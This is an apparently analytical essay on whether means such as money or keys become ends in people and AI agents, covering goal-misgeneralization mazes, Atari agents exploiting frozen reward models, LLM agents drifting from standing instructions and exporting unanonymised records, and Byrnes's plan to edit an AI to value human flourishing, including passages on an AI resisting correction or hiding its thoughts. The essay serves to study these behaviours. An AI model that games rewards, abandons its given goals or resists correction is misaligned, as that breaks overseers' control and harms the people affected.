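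In *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), Ross and Spurrett argue that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to explain much about money, because it is unclear whether even sex, food and actual drugs should count as tools or as drugs. They add that problem gamblers seem to be motivated in the way that drug addicts are, and they mean this literally.

These theories have different consequences for a machine. If the tool theory is right, the value of money is a forecast that should fall when money stops being useful. If money works as a drug, it triggers innate drives, and a machine would become attached to it in that way only if its programmers had written a reward function that money could trigger. Conditioning carries over to machines most easily, since any system that learns by temporal differences could acquire an attachment to money from experience,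 whatever its reward function contained. The exchange in the journal doesn't settle how long that attachment would last once money stopped helping.

### What brain scans can show

If brain scans show that money activates the same regions as food, the brain might seem to treat money as a reward in its own right. Reimann, MacInnis and Bechara, in *Can Smaller Meals Make You Happy*, found that food and the prospect of a non-food prize both activate the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives many of the signals from dopamine neurons. Their work builds on earlier comparisons of food with money. They also found that such prizes motivated people more when described as possible than when described as probable or certain.

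The overlap would appear whether people wanted money for itself or only for what it buys. In the calculation with the job and the meal, money had a high value only because it predicted the meal. A brain that computes values and prediction errors should respond to unexpected money as it does to unexpected food, as long as money buys food. A scan also averages the activity of many neurons at each point, so two rewards can activate the same spot while exciting different cells.

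A more informative study would use devaluation, a method from animal research. Researchers could scan people as they received tokens that they knew could no longer buy anything. If the striatum still responded as it did before the change, that would be evidence that the tokens' value had outlasted their use. The response might still reflect an old estimate of value that was gradually falling, and only repeated sessions could show whether it was.

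### Liking by association

The experiments so far have been about means. The most relevant one on correlates is by the psychologists Elliott Wimmer and Daphna Shohamy. Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions* reports that 28 people did three tasks in a brain scanner. They first saw pairs of images, then learned that some images from those pairs brought money and others didn't. Finally, they chose between images that had never brought money themselves but had appeared with ones that later did or didn't.

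In *Preference by Association*, Wimmer and Shohamy (2012) found that people tended to choose the image whose partner had earned them money. Brain scans showed a likely reason. When people received money for one image, their brains reactivated the memory of its partner, which wasn't on the screen. The bias was stronger when this reactivation was stronger, when the hippocampus, a region important for memory, was more active, and when memory and reward regions communicated more closely.

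The people were trained in the same order as the rats that heard the preconditioned click. Those rats took the click as a sign of food but wouldn't work to hear it. Simple TD learning fits the rats' results better than the people's.

The difference has two good explanations. The first is that people rehearse. If the partner comes to mind at the moment of reward, it is in a sense present, and the reward can raise its value. This is close to Byrnes's proposal that value spreads through thought as well as through events. The reactivation seen in the scanner is the most direct evidence for it in these experiments, but it is a correlation in a small group, and nobody blocked the reactivation to see whether the bias would vanish.

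The second is that the two experiments measured different things. People trying to win money may choose the image that seems more likely to pay. That would be an inference about reward, like the rat's visit to the food cup when it hears the click. A closer equivalent of the rat's lever would be a test of whether people would give up time or effort just to look at the partner image, with no money on offer. The experiment shows that reward can bias people towards a mere correlate, but until someone runs such a test, we won't know whether they value the correlate itself.

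Medical Xpress' *Study links hippocampus with unconscious bias* (2012) mentions possible applications, such as designing product logos that borrow the appeal of older products and explaining racism as guilt by association. These are extrapolations from laboratory experiments in which participants had known the images for less than a day.

Research on evaluative conditioning measures liking more directly. Experimenters show people something neutral, such as an unfamiliar face or brand, together with something they like or dislike, then ask how they feel about the neutral thing. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average shift in liking of about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The effect was larger in people who had noticed the pairing, and it was smaller but still present after experimenters had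 repeatedly shown the neutral thing on its own.

So liking can spread to correlates, and seeing a correlate alone removes only some of that liking. People in these experiments seem to fall between the learner that records a zero each time and the one that relies on its own guess.

Likings acquired by association do change when the source of the liking changes. In *Changing Likes and Dislikes Through the Back Door*, Walther, Gawronski and colleagues (2009) first got people to like a neutral face by showing it with a likeable person. When people then learned bad things about that person, they also liked the neutral face less, although nobody had shown them the two together again. Their liking for the face evidently still depended on its source. Parkinson's rats, by contrast, kept working for a cue after the sugar water had made them sick. However, liking a face takes no effort, and the people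 in this study did not have to work for one as the rats did for the cue.

### Wanted or merely useful

While a means is still helping, wanting it for its own sake looks the same as wanting it for its usefulness. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs people who keep pursuing the means after it has stopped helping, know that it has stopped, and get no other reward from it. Each of the familiar explanations for the love of money describes a way one of these conditions can fail.

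Much of what looks like greed in ordinary life is sensible saving for an uncertain future. A rich person may live to 100, fall ill or have a child who needs help, so they have good reason to gather more than they expect to use. In the chocolate experiment, the rule against leftovers excluded saving for later. Nobody could go back for more, so uncertainty about appetite might justify earning one or two chocolates too many, but not six. In the joke experiment, a surplus did harm.

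Status probably explains little of the result in the chocolate task, because people did it individually and couldn't compare their pile with anyone else's. Status is harder to rule out outside the laboratory, where a miser's fortune may keep bringing admiration, and it may explain a great deal about how millionaires behave.

The remaining explanation is habit, meaning doing what one has usually done without checking the result, and it best explains the laboratory findings. People worked about as much whether the pay was good or bad, stopped near the right number when a question made them think of one, and did somewhat better on a second visit. These results don't suggest a strong desire for chocolates or jokes for their own sake. The greedy people in Zeelenberg's studies are the closest to an exception, because they overearned more and said that wealth mattered more to them.

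A means can also become useless in two ways, and people handle them very differently. It can stop working, like a banknote that the central bank has withdrawn. Almost everyone stops earning such notes after one announcement, without needing years of disappointment, because their knowledge of cause and effect overrides whatever value the notes had built up. Or it can keep working when the person already has more than they can use. There is no announcement then, each further coin is as good as the last, and nothing about earning it signals that it is time to stop.

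Mill's miser and Hsee's high earners are both in the second situation. An AI that valued human flourishing could be in it too, if its money still bought useful things and there was no obvious point at which it had enough. In the joke experiment, a single question from the experimenters was enough to correct the excess, but most people who weren't asked it apparently didn't think of it themselves.

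## Experiments with trained AI agents

Researchers know exactly what rewards an AI agent because they write its reward function, which they can't do for a rat or a miser. If the agent keeps gathering something that earns it nothing, they don't have to consider whether a hidden drive for admiration or an instinct for rubbing coins is the cause.

### Keys with nothing left to open

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest brings reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

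The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays pictures of the collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect these pictures, leaving chests unopened.

The agent loses little reward by fetching spare keys first if it still opens the chests in the end. The discount factor was 0.999, so a delay of 100 steps reduces the value of the last chest by about a tenth. If the agent chases the pictures, it gets no reward from the remaining chests.

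The agent's training explains this behaviour without any drift. While chests outnumbered keys, a key twenty steps from a chest was worth 98% of the chest's reward, so a critic that valued keys that highly was accurate. The agent then faced the new mazes without any chance to learn from them, much like a rat in the first minutes of a devaluation test. It kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have stopped after a few hundred useless keys, or whether its critic overrated spare keys at all. The agent may just have learned a routine of fetching keys first.

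In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game and measured how many useless keys an agent must see in training before it stops over-collecting. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, and only these could teach the agent that some keys are useless. They varied the share of these mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

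With standard training, agents kept collecting too many keys until the share reached about 10%. About 1% was enough in a simpler game, where a mouse could learn to go for a dish that usually held the cheese. So it isn't enough for a learner to register a zero when a means fails. If failures are rare, an agent that always fetches every key still scores nearly as well as possible in training, so it has little pressure to learn the difference.

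Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses a second program to pick training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When the program could calculate the best score exactly, the most flexible version kept agents on the right goal at every share tested. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past successes, the same version did worse than standard training in keys and chests. An agent seldom does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so its past scores were a poor basis for estimating the best possible one.

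### The wall beside the coin

In CoinRun, another game from the 2021 experiments, the agent could mistake something correlated with its goal for the goal itself. The agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

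The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, whose estimates the actor learned from. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

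This critic gave nearly all the credit to the surroundings, whereas a simple critic that adds up the values of features would have split it equally between the coin and the wall. Perhaps a neural network can pick out a large wall more easily than a small coin. In the additive critic, a feature whose value is learned nine times as fast as another's ends up with nine tenths of the credit, and no error remains to correct the split.

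The actor, by contrast, had learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Moving right had been a means of reaching the coin, while the wall was only correlated with it. So even with a correct reward function, the same agent's actor pursued the means while its critic valued the correlate.

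An agent's behavior may not match its critic's value estimates, so reading the critic may not reliably predict what the agent will do. This mismatch may matter less for a machine built on Byrnes's model, because in that model the valence of a thought directly determines whether the thought stays.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A similar maze experiment needed more variety. The agent had learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. When the researchers scattered the cheese around a region near the corner during training, the agent still relied on the location until the region became quite large.

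### Values left over from earlier training

The key collector and the coin runner had both finished learning before their tests. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked at what happens to an agent's preferences when training continues with a different reward. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, and 96 of the 108 agents went through both.

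Afterwards, Brown and Young tested 276 pairs of objects by putting two objects in each maze and recording which one the agent reached first. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back, giving each object a single score correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

Features of the first goal kept attracting agents after the second stage, even when those features were not part of the second goal. The agents never met the old object during the second stage, however, so this may not be a case of value outlasting its source. An agent that had learned to pursue crosses and then trained on rings kept its preference for crosses because it had no chance to discover that they no longer brought reward.

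Brown and Young also found something close to blocking. When the two goals shared a feature, such as both being crosses, the agents valued the new colour much less than they would have if the shape had been new too. This result is encouraging for designers who want to protect an anchor by giving it value early, though the experiment didn't include means that come before the goal.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one learning algorithm. The order of the two stages had real effects in some cases, but a model that ignored the order predicted the agents' preferences nearly as well as one that included it.

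### Stuck at the top of a ladder

In an older experiment, the mistake was in the reward function. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without giving them the score (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). A separate network, the reward model, learned what to reward from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. People compared the clips in some runs, but in most runs a program compared them using the real score.

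The method worked well in most games while new judgements kept coming in. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their reward from the models rose dramatically while their real scores fell.

Marklund and colleagues describe what the agents did in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

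The ladder is a clear case of a means treated as an end. The top rung should have a high value because an agent there is closer to the key, but standing on it achieves nothing by itself. The reward model rewarded standing there anyway. An agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the rung forever, so standing there brought more total reward. The middle state of the three-state example trapped agents in the same way.

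The behaviour in Private Eye has another possible cause. The agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that the reward model rewarded near misses. A near miss looks like a catch but doesn't bring the agent closer to one, so it isn't a means. The reward model may have failed to distinguish near misses from catches.

Even the mistake on the ladder may not have come from people, because the frozen models seem to have learned from the judgements of a program that neither favoured nor penalised ladders. Ibarz and colleagues suggest the timing of rewards was part of the problem. A model that learns from whole clips can only roughly locate the moment that earned the points, so it may give some credit to the moments just before.

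In Pong and Breakout, the human judges turned a means into an end by giving priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward function sometimes made it worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In other cases, judges tried to encourage exploration but created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

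Agents persistently exploited the reward model only after the researchers stopped updating it. Before that, judges were still comparing clips, so as soon as an agent began to use a loophole often, they could prefer clips without it.

### Language models with a temporary goal

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word "intrinsification" for coming to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means, and suggests that this could happen to AI agents. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of it in agents built on language models.

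Their results are not evidence about temporal-difference learning. The models' weights did not change during the tests, and the agents had no critic whose estimates could spread from one concept to another. Any drift took place within the context, which is the running record of instructions, messages and past actions that a model reads before it acts, so the drift would not carry over to a new conversation.

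In the experiment, each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its standing instructions told it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. Once the fund met a target, the agent had to notice this, return to cutting emissions, and sell its high-emission shares. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 trading quarters, then watched the agent for ten more.

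Each agent received two drift scores from 0 to 1, both based on comparison with an agent that had never pursued profit. One score measured how much less of its money the agent put into low-emission shares. The other measured how much more of its portfolio was still in high-emission shares at the end.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment score was 0 in all 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell its old shares in the hardest conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost all the right purchases but kept more and more of the wrong shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 quarters. GPT-4o also drifted substantially.

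Arguments from stakeholders could cause drift even without a temporary goal. When agents were told to maximise profit and stakeholders' messages pressed them to cut emissions, their investment scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the two goals swapped, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling agents to ignore everything except their assigned goal reduced the drift significantly in every case.

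Arike and colleagues think the agents were mostly copying their own past behaviour. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instructions doesn't explain the drift. When they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The models most susceptible to the nonsense replies also tended to drift most in the main experiment, though most of these correlations weren't statistically significant.

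Copying is closer to habit than to valuing profit, but the agents' descriptions of their goals changed too. After a profit phase followed by pressure to keep pursuing profit, GPT-4o mini usually described its goal as something close to profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

Newer models resist this drift better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the tests with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure alone. The researchers then made emissions the temporary goal and profit the main one. The models consistently recognised when the temporary goal had ended, and all but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B drifted little afterwards.

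The drift often returned when a newer model took over a simulation from GPT-4o mini and inherited its record of bad decisions. When the temporary phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models generally put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the environmental shares that GPT-4o mini had bought, despite instructions to use the whole budget. In a second simulation, where agents prioritized patients in an emergency room, most of the models recovered fully.

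Some agents also drift more easily in one direction than the other. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another. The code included comments with arguments for favouring the other value. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per condition.

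When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favour efficiency over security and the comments argued for security, it obeyed at first but broke the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It showed no such drift when it was instructed to favour security and the comments argued for efficiency. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also abandoned instructions to put usefulness before privacy, but almost never abandoned instructions to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, and sometimes exported people's records without anonymising them after comments argued that the full data was more useful.

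Some of this may be good judgement. One comment warned that auditors had found personal data in the output and that the company could face major fines, which is a decent reason to question an instruction. The tasks also involved no means that could become an end in itself. But the results suggest that a goal given in a prompt is more secure when it agrees with what the model learned to favour in training.

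### The missing experiment

None of these studies held an anchor's value fixed while a critic kept learning about everything else. This is the case that matters most for brain-like AI, and researchers could test it in the keys-and-chests maze. They would fix the value of an open chest at 1 and train an agent until it reliably used keys to open chests. Then they would change the locks so that no key fitted, but leave a few chests open so that the agent could still reach the anchor. They would let the critic keep learning and count how many useless keys the agent picked up over the next few million steps. To test a correlate, they could put a lamp beside every chest during training and move the lamps away later.

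The result should depend on what the critic learns from. An agent that learns only from new experience should lose interest in keys as they keep failing. But many agents also learn from stored memories, and Ibarz and colleagues trained agents that permanently kept an expert's demonstrations in memory. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent tries each key one step after picking it up. If nine updates in ten replay old successes and one uses a new failure, the value of a key settles at about 0.81 instead of falling to 0. Researchers could also test a critic that defers to its own guess, as in Byrnes's model.

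The agent's values would have drifted if it never stopped collecting useless keys, no matter how many had failed, or if it chose a useless key over an open chest. In the original keys-and-chests work, one training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so a laboratory could try many versions.

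## The case of an AI made to value human flourishing

In 2023 Steven Byrnes described a plan for brain-like AI in which the designers set the right value by hand. The plan's success depends largely on what learning then does to that value, so it is a good test case for drift. Byrnes had no strong reason to think the plan would or wouldn't work, but it was roughly what he would suggest trying if someone published a recipe for dangerously capable brain-like AI the next day. He was hoping for a future much better than the present, which is an easier target than the best possible future.

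### The moon-lover

Byrnes introduces the plan with a human example. Suppose a teenager hears the person they admire most say that the moon is the best thing in the world, and the remark permanently changes how the teenager feels about it. They may spend evenings looking at the moon, collect moon-themed trading cards and volunteer when NASA wants astronauts to go there. They would also try hard to stop a supervillain who planned to blow it up.

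On Byrnes's account, the admired person's remark raised the valence of a single concept. This made thoughts containing that concept more appealing, including thoughts of trading cards, which the person hadn't mentioned. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* explains how such a liking leads to action. If the idea of having a sandwich for dinner appeals to someone, so does a more specific idea that contains it, such as walking to a certain restaurant and eating a sandwich there. That idea is specific enough to act on, so the person sets off. In the same way, liking the moon could lead the moon-lover to fill in NASA's application form.

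The supervillain is harder to explain. The thought of the moon exploding contains the moon, so adding up the valences of its parts would make the thought attractive. In 2023 Byrnes suggested that this thought has two steps, with the moon present in the first and absent in the second, and that the drop between them feels bad. If the moon is worth 10 and an empty sky 0, the change is −10, much like a negative TD error. He left the details open. His 2026 answer for such reversals relies mainly on innate drives that override the learned guess, so an AI without humanlike drives would need some other mechanism. Without one, the AI could enjoy thinking about human flourishing but not mind the thought of losing it, and then it wouldn't act to protect it.

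Byrnes also admits that it makes little sense to call the moon good. Plans and states of the world can be good, because someone can carry out a plan or try to bring about a state of the world, but the moon is neither. A clever moon-lover would notice this but might go on loving the moon anyway, because any chain of reasons has to end in something that simply appeals. Telling people to put pebbles in their ears only because their ears have no pebbles in them won't persuade anyone, since the reason doesn't connect to anything they care about. For a person who values the moon far more than friendship, justice or food, many arguments will end at the moon.

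### From the moon to human flourishing

For an AI, the plan has four steps:

1. Train the AI until it has a basic understanding of the world, can make plans, and has learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language.
2. Find the neural activity that represents this concept, for example by showing the AI videos and recording what is active when a character says the words.
3. Edit the critic so that this activity has an extremely high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.
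4. Let the AI run.

The edit has to come after the AI understands the concept but before it is willing and able to resist, for instance by making secret copies of itself or disguising its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points. Isolating the AI or restricting its early training to passive observation might help.

"Human flourishing" is only his example, and he considers the best target an open question. He thinks the target must be a single concept rather than a long philosophical formula, and that the AI must be able to recognise real situations that fit it. A concept such as "I am being helpful" would be harder to find, because the designers would need to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell from its actions whether it was pretending.

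Byrnes argues that the AI wouldn't take the short cut of making itself believe that people were flourishing, provided that its concept of flourishing was about real people to begin with. He compares it to the moon-lover, who wouldn't respond to the supervillain by arranging to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. Both would judge a plan to deceive themselves by their current values, and the moon-lover values the real moon.

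### Why the means must gain valence

If every other valence stayed at zero, the AI might be useless. It would have no reason to recharge its battery unless it thought "I'll recharge, and this will eventually help people flourish". An all-knowing planner could connect every chore to the final goal. Byrnes doubts that any real machine could do this, and thinks it would have to assign positive valence directly to useful steps.

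In his view, brains already do this. If keeping a to-do list helps bring about something with positive valence, the list gains some valence too after a couple of repetitions. This stored valence saves the brain from working out again why the list is worth keeping. So after the edit, the designers could let the AI's old valences fade while the same kind of learning gave new ones to whatever helped people flourish.

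The plan needs value to spread to means, because an AI that valued only its anchor would get little done. Byrnes himself points out the resulting problem that the code has no fundamental distinction between means and ends, so both the list and human flourishing end up with a positive valence. The AI might reflect on the meaning of life and choose the list over human flourishing.

He replies that a means ends up with less valence than the thing it serves, so it is reasonable to hope that flourishing will keep far more valence than anything else and determine what the AI decides to do. He could accept less, as long as the AI keeps some fondness for flourishing. But he admits that he doesn't know whether the AI would choose the means instead.

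### One means, and several together

The reply works best if a lot of value is lost at each step. An AI that planned for the long term would lose very little, so the gap would be much smaller than Byrnes hopes. The reply also assumes that the anchor keeps its valence, but the 2023 plan includes no step to protect that valence from ordinary TD learning.

A larger difficulty is that plans usually contain several concepts, whose valences have to be combined. In both the 2023 plan and *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes says that valence is additive over the parts of a thought, and then that it is a kind of weighted average of them. Whether it is a sum or an average hardly matters for a thought about a moon poster, but it can reverse the decision when an AI is choosing between its anchor and a collection of means.

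Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10, while money, influence and computing power have 4 each, which would be about right if each led to flourishing four times in ten. With equal weight on every concept, the two rules give these scores:

| Plan | Valences of its parts | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people flourish | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gather money, influence and computing power | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 |
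| Gather all three and use them to help people flourish | 4, 4, 4, 10 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Help people flourish by doing two dull chores | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 3.3 |

If valences add up, gathering the three means has a higher total than helping people directly, although each means has less than half the anchor's valence. If valences are averaged, means at 4 can't reach 10, however many there are, so Byrnes's reply holds in this test.

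The last row shows that averaging has a weakness too. Two chores with no valence dilute the anchor so much that the plan scores below gathering money, influence and computing power, unless the AI keeps most of its attention on the result.

If each of the three means offers an independent 40% chance of the same good outcome, worth 10, together they offer a 78% chance, so the plan to gather them should be worth about 7.8. The sum of 12 is too high and the average of 4 is too low. Learning could lower the sum if the AI kept thinking the plan through to its result, since a plan that scores 12 would then lead to a thought worth only 10. If the AI enjoyed gathering and seldom thought about the result, its learning would correct the sum less.

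Adding valences is reassuring in one way, because the plan that uses the means to help people gets the highest score in the table. An AI that added valences would gain by including flourishing in its plans wherever it could. The danger comes when it has to give something up. A plan to give away all its money, influence and computing power to help people flourish also scores 22 under a simple sum, because it contains the same four concepts. The AI needs some further mechanism to distinguish gaining a thing from losing it, and the theory's lack of one also made the supervillain hard to explain.

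Both descriptions could be right if the weights depend on attention. The result is an average if the AI divides a fixed amount of attention among the concepts in a thought, and a sum if each concept keeps its full weight however many others are present. Between these extremes, the three means together outweigh the anchor if each keeps more than five sixths of the weight it would have alone. Nobody knows where the human brain falls on this scale, but designers of a brain-like AI could find out for their own machine, since they would write the rule or could measure it.

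### What reflection would do

Byrnes expects the conflict between means and anchor to become acute when the AI reflects on what it cares about. In his model, reflection is just more thinking governed by valence, and no separate process decides between competing valences. *Valence & Normativity* describes a person noticing that some of their preferences are inconsistent and thinking further thoughts in which the preferences "duke it out". The brain keeps updating both its beliefs and its desires during this process, so the preferences themselves can change.

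The anchor would start with an advantage, because thoughts that favoured it would usually be more appealing and last longer. But the AI would also come to like or dislike certain ways of thinking, and these could favour either the anchor or the means. If it came to like asking what each thing is for, it would notice that the list is for something else. If it came to like trusting whatever has worked before, it would favour means with a long record of success. Either habit could develop in a machine that started with the right anchor. Byrnes thinks human moral reflection could even cycle endlessly between unsatisfactory positions.

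Another obstacle is that thoughts with negative valence tend to disappear before they can be followed through. The AI would need to consider whether its favourite project had stopped helping anyone, which is an unpleasant thought. Byrnes sees this problem in people, who spend too little time thinking about how their own hopeful plans might fail. They can sometimes get round it by rephrasing the problem, for instance by thinking about winning a war instead of losing it. An AI could similarly look for a project that would help more, which is more pleasant than thinking that the present one is useless.

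Asking the AI what it valued would not reliably show how the contest had gone. Byrnes points out that people often sincerely say they value being a good friend but are bad friends. When they say it, they are thinking mostly about saying it and how it will sound, and much less about the effort that friendship takes. For the AI, the sentence "I care about human flourishing" would contain its highest-valence concept, so it would probably find the sentence appealing to say, however it went on to act.

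Byrnes's weaker hope, that some fondness for flourishing survives, is more likely to come true than his stronger one. How much good that fondness would do depends on what else the AI wants. An AI with a little fondness for people might look after them when it had to give up little to do so, but still sacrifice them when they stood in the way of something it had come to like more.

### Values that only seem final

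A commenter on the 2023 plan questioned whether anyone could install a final value this way, distinguishing two senses of "final". A value may be final in that the person who holds it isn't aware of anything further it serves, or in that it actually serves nothing further, so no discovery of a purpose could change it. People can easily tell that they hold a value of the first kind. To be sure it is also of the second kind, they would have to rule out any such discovery, and they may merely have failed to imagine one.

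The commenter's main example is a child who loves sweets and doesn't connect them with any other goal. The child's parents allow unlimited sweets, and the child feels sick and gradually comes to prefer food that is good for its body. The commenter concludes that the love of sweets was serving health all along without the child knowing it. The love of the moon might fade in a similar way. A teenager who copies the tastes of impressive people may lose interest once they see those tastes differently.

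Byrnes explains the story of the sweets differently. Eating them brought reward, so the idea of eating lots of sweets gained positive valence. Then the child overate, brainstem circuits produced negative reward, and the idea lost its appeal. The child's values changed because a built-in signal changed them, not because the child discovered a hidden purpose. Byrnes deliberately designed his imaginary AI to have more or less no such signal, apart from the single edit that makes it value flourishing. The admired person in the moon story is only a way of getting the value into someone's head and has no role after that.

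The commenter accepted much of this mechanism but thought it left out the larger process by which people's desires become wiser and more coherent. Byrnes replied that he was concentrating on an AI's present desires because it uses them to choose its plans. If it releases a plague today, regretting it tomorrow helps nobody. The commenter was less worried about this case, since a machine clever enough to destroy humanity should also be clever enough not to destroy something it might later want. But this would restrain the machine only if it now cares about what it will want later, which Byrnes's model does not guarantee. The commenter also expected attempts to lock in good values to fail in the long run, because either the AI would find a way around them or a less constrained AI would outcompete it.

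Byrnes has the better explanation on the narrower question of the sweets, because he identifies what changed the child's desire. But the commenter's distinction helps the plan more than it hurts it. A to-do list that the AI had come to like would be final only in the first sense. If the AI asked what the list was for, it could find the answer in its world-model, and if the list no longer served that purpose, the disappointing thought could lower the list's valence. Flourishing would have no further purpose for the AI to discover, since the designers gave flourishing its valence directly. An AI that often asked what things were for would therefore tend to return to flourishing.

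This protection isn't complete, because knowing where a desire came from doesn't always remove it. The commenter says he wouldn't have married his wife if she hadn't cared for him too, but he now cares about her without calculating what he gets in return. An AI's attachment to influence or computing power could become independent of its origins in the same way.

### Intrinsification

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that means may well become ends, through the process they call intrinsification. Like Byrnes's plan, their argument starts with designers who have succeeded in directing an early AI towards human values. They ask how its goals could change later.

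They explain the process with money. When a person buys something they want, their brain produces a reward signal. People usually have money when this happens, so the brain comes to associate money with the reward, until getting money can trigger the signal even if the person buys nothing. An AI trained by reinforcement learning might likewise start to seek conditions that often accompany its success. They think power could be one of these conditions. An agent that repeatedly did better when it had more power might come to want power in general, beyond the kinds its tasks required.

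As they describe it, an AI could intrinsify a correlate as easily as a means, because the condition only has to coincide with success. They also assume that the AI will keep learning after its initial training, because a useful AI will have to adapt. They call intrinsification in AI agents "feasible" and describe their discussion of changing goals as the most speculative part of their work.

Much of this agrees with Byrnes, who also expects means to acquire positive valence. The disagreement is about what happens to the original goal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside warn that a loyal agent could start pursuing a new goal without regard for human wellbeing. That would require the new goal to outscore the old one or the old one to fade, and association alone doesn't ensure either. If the AI compared them one at a time, a liking for power scored at 4 might do little harm beside a liking for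 flourishing scored at 10.

Their explanation also leaves out what happens when the means stops working. A TD learner that registered each failure would gradually stop valuing useless money, and the brain scans they cite can't show whether people value money for itself. So intrinsification is a good reason to expect means to gain value, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep it permanently.

### Tagging the wrong concept

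Byrnes's plan could also fail without any drift, if the designers gave high valence to the wrong concept. For example, they might look for the neurons that are active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", and find the ones that represent a person saying those words. The AI would then value the words, or perhaps videos of people saying them, instead of human flourishing.

Byrnes accepts that this could happen. He proposes checking the candidate neurons before the edit by studying when they are active and what they connect to. He also thinks the AI must understand that the world is real and videos are not, which might require some training in a robot body.

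The commenter who discussed final values added that an AI might resist having this mistake corrected. Some people who value harmony in a group only avoid conflict, which keeps the group from settling its quarrels. When somebody points this out, they judge the criticism by the values they already have and reject it. Similarly, someone who already took the paper circle for the moon would see little reason to switch to protecting a distant rock, which is much harder. So judging changes by current values, which prevents a well-aimed AI from deceiving itself, could also stop an AI with the wrong values from improving them.

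### When the concept breaks down

The other failure comes later and affects the concept itself. Byrnes describes an AI's idea of human flourishing as a loose bundle of associations that fit together well enough in familiar situations. New technology or knowledge could separate them. For example, people might want to change themselves so much that they were no longer clearly human, and the AI might prevent this because "transhuman flourishing" was a poor match for its concept. The concept would keep its valence but would no longer match what the designers had in mind.

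In 2023 Byrnes could only hope that this would turn out well. By 2025 he was more pessimistic about the plan, because he expected concepts to break down rather than value to drift towards means. He had come to think that "human flourishing" looks more robust to people than it would be in an AI. For people, the phrase is close to a synonym for "good". When asked whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and consult their own moral reactions, so the concept always seems to give a sensible answer. An AI without human social drives would have only the associations it had learned. If these conflicted, it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the broken concept with new ones that had no valence, and become indifferent to people.

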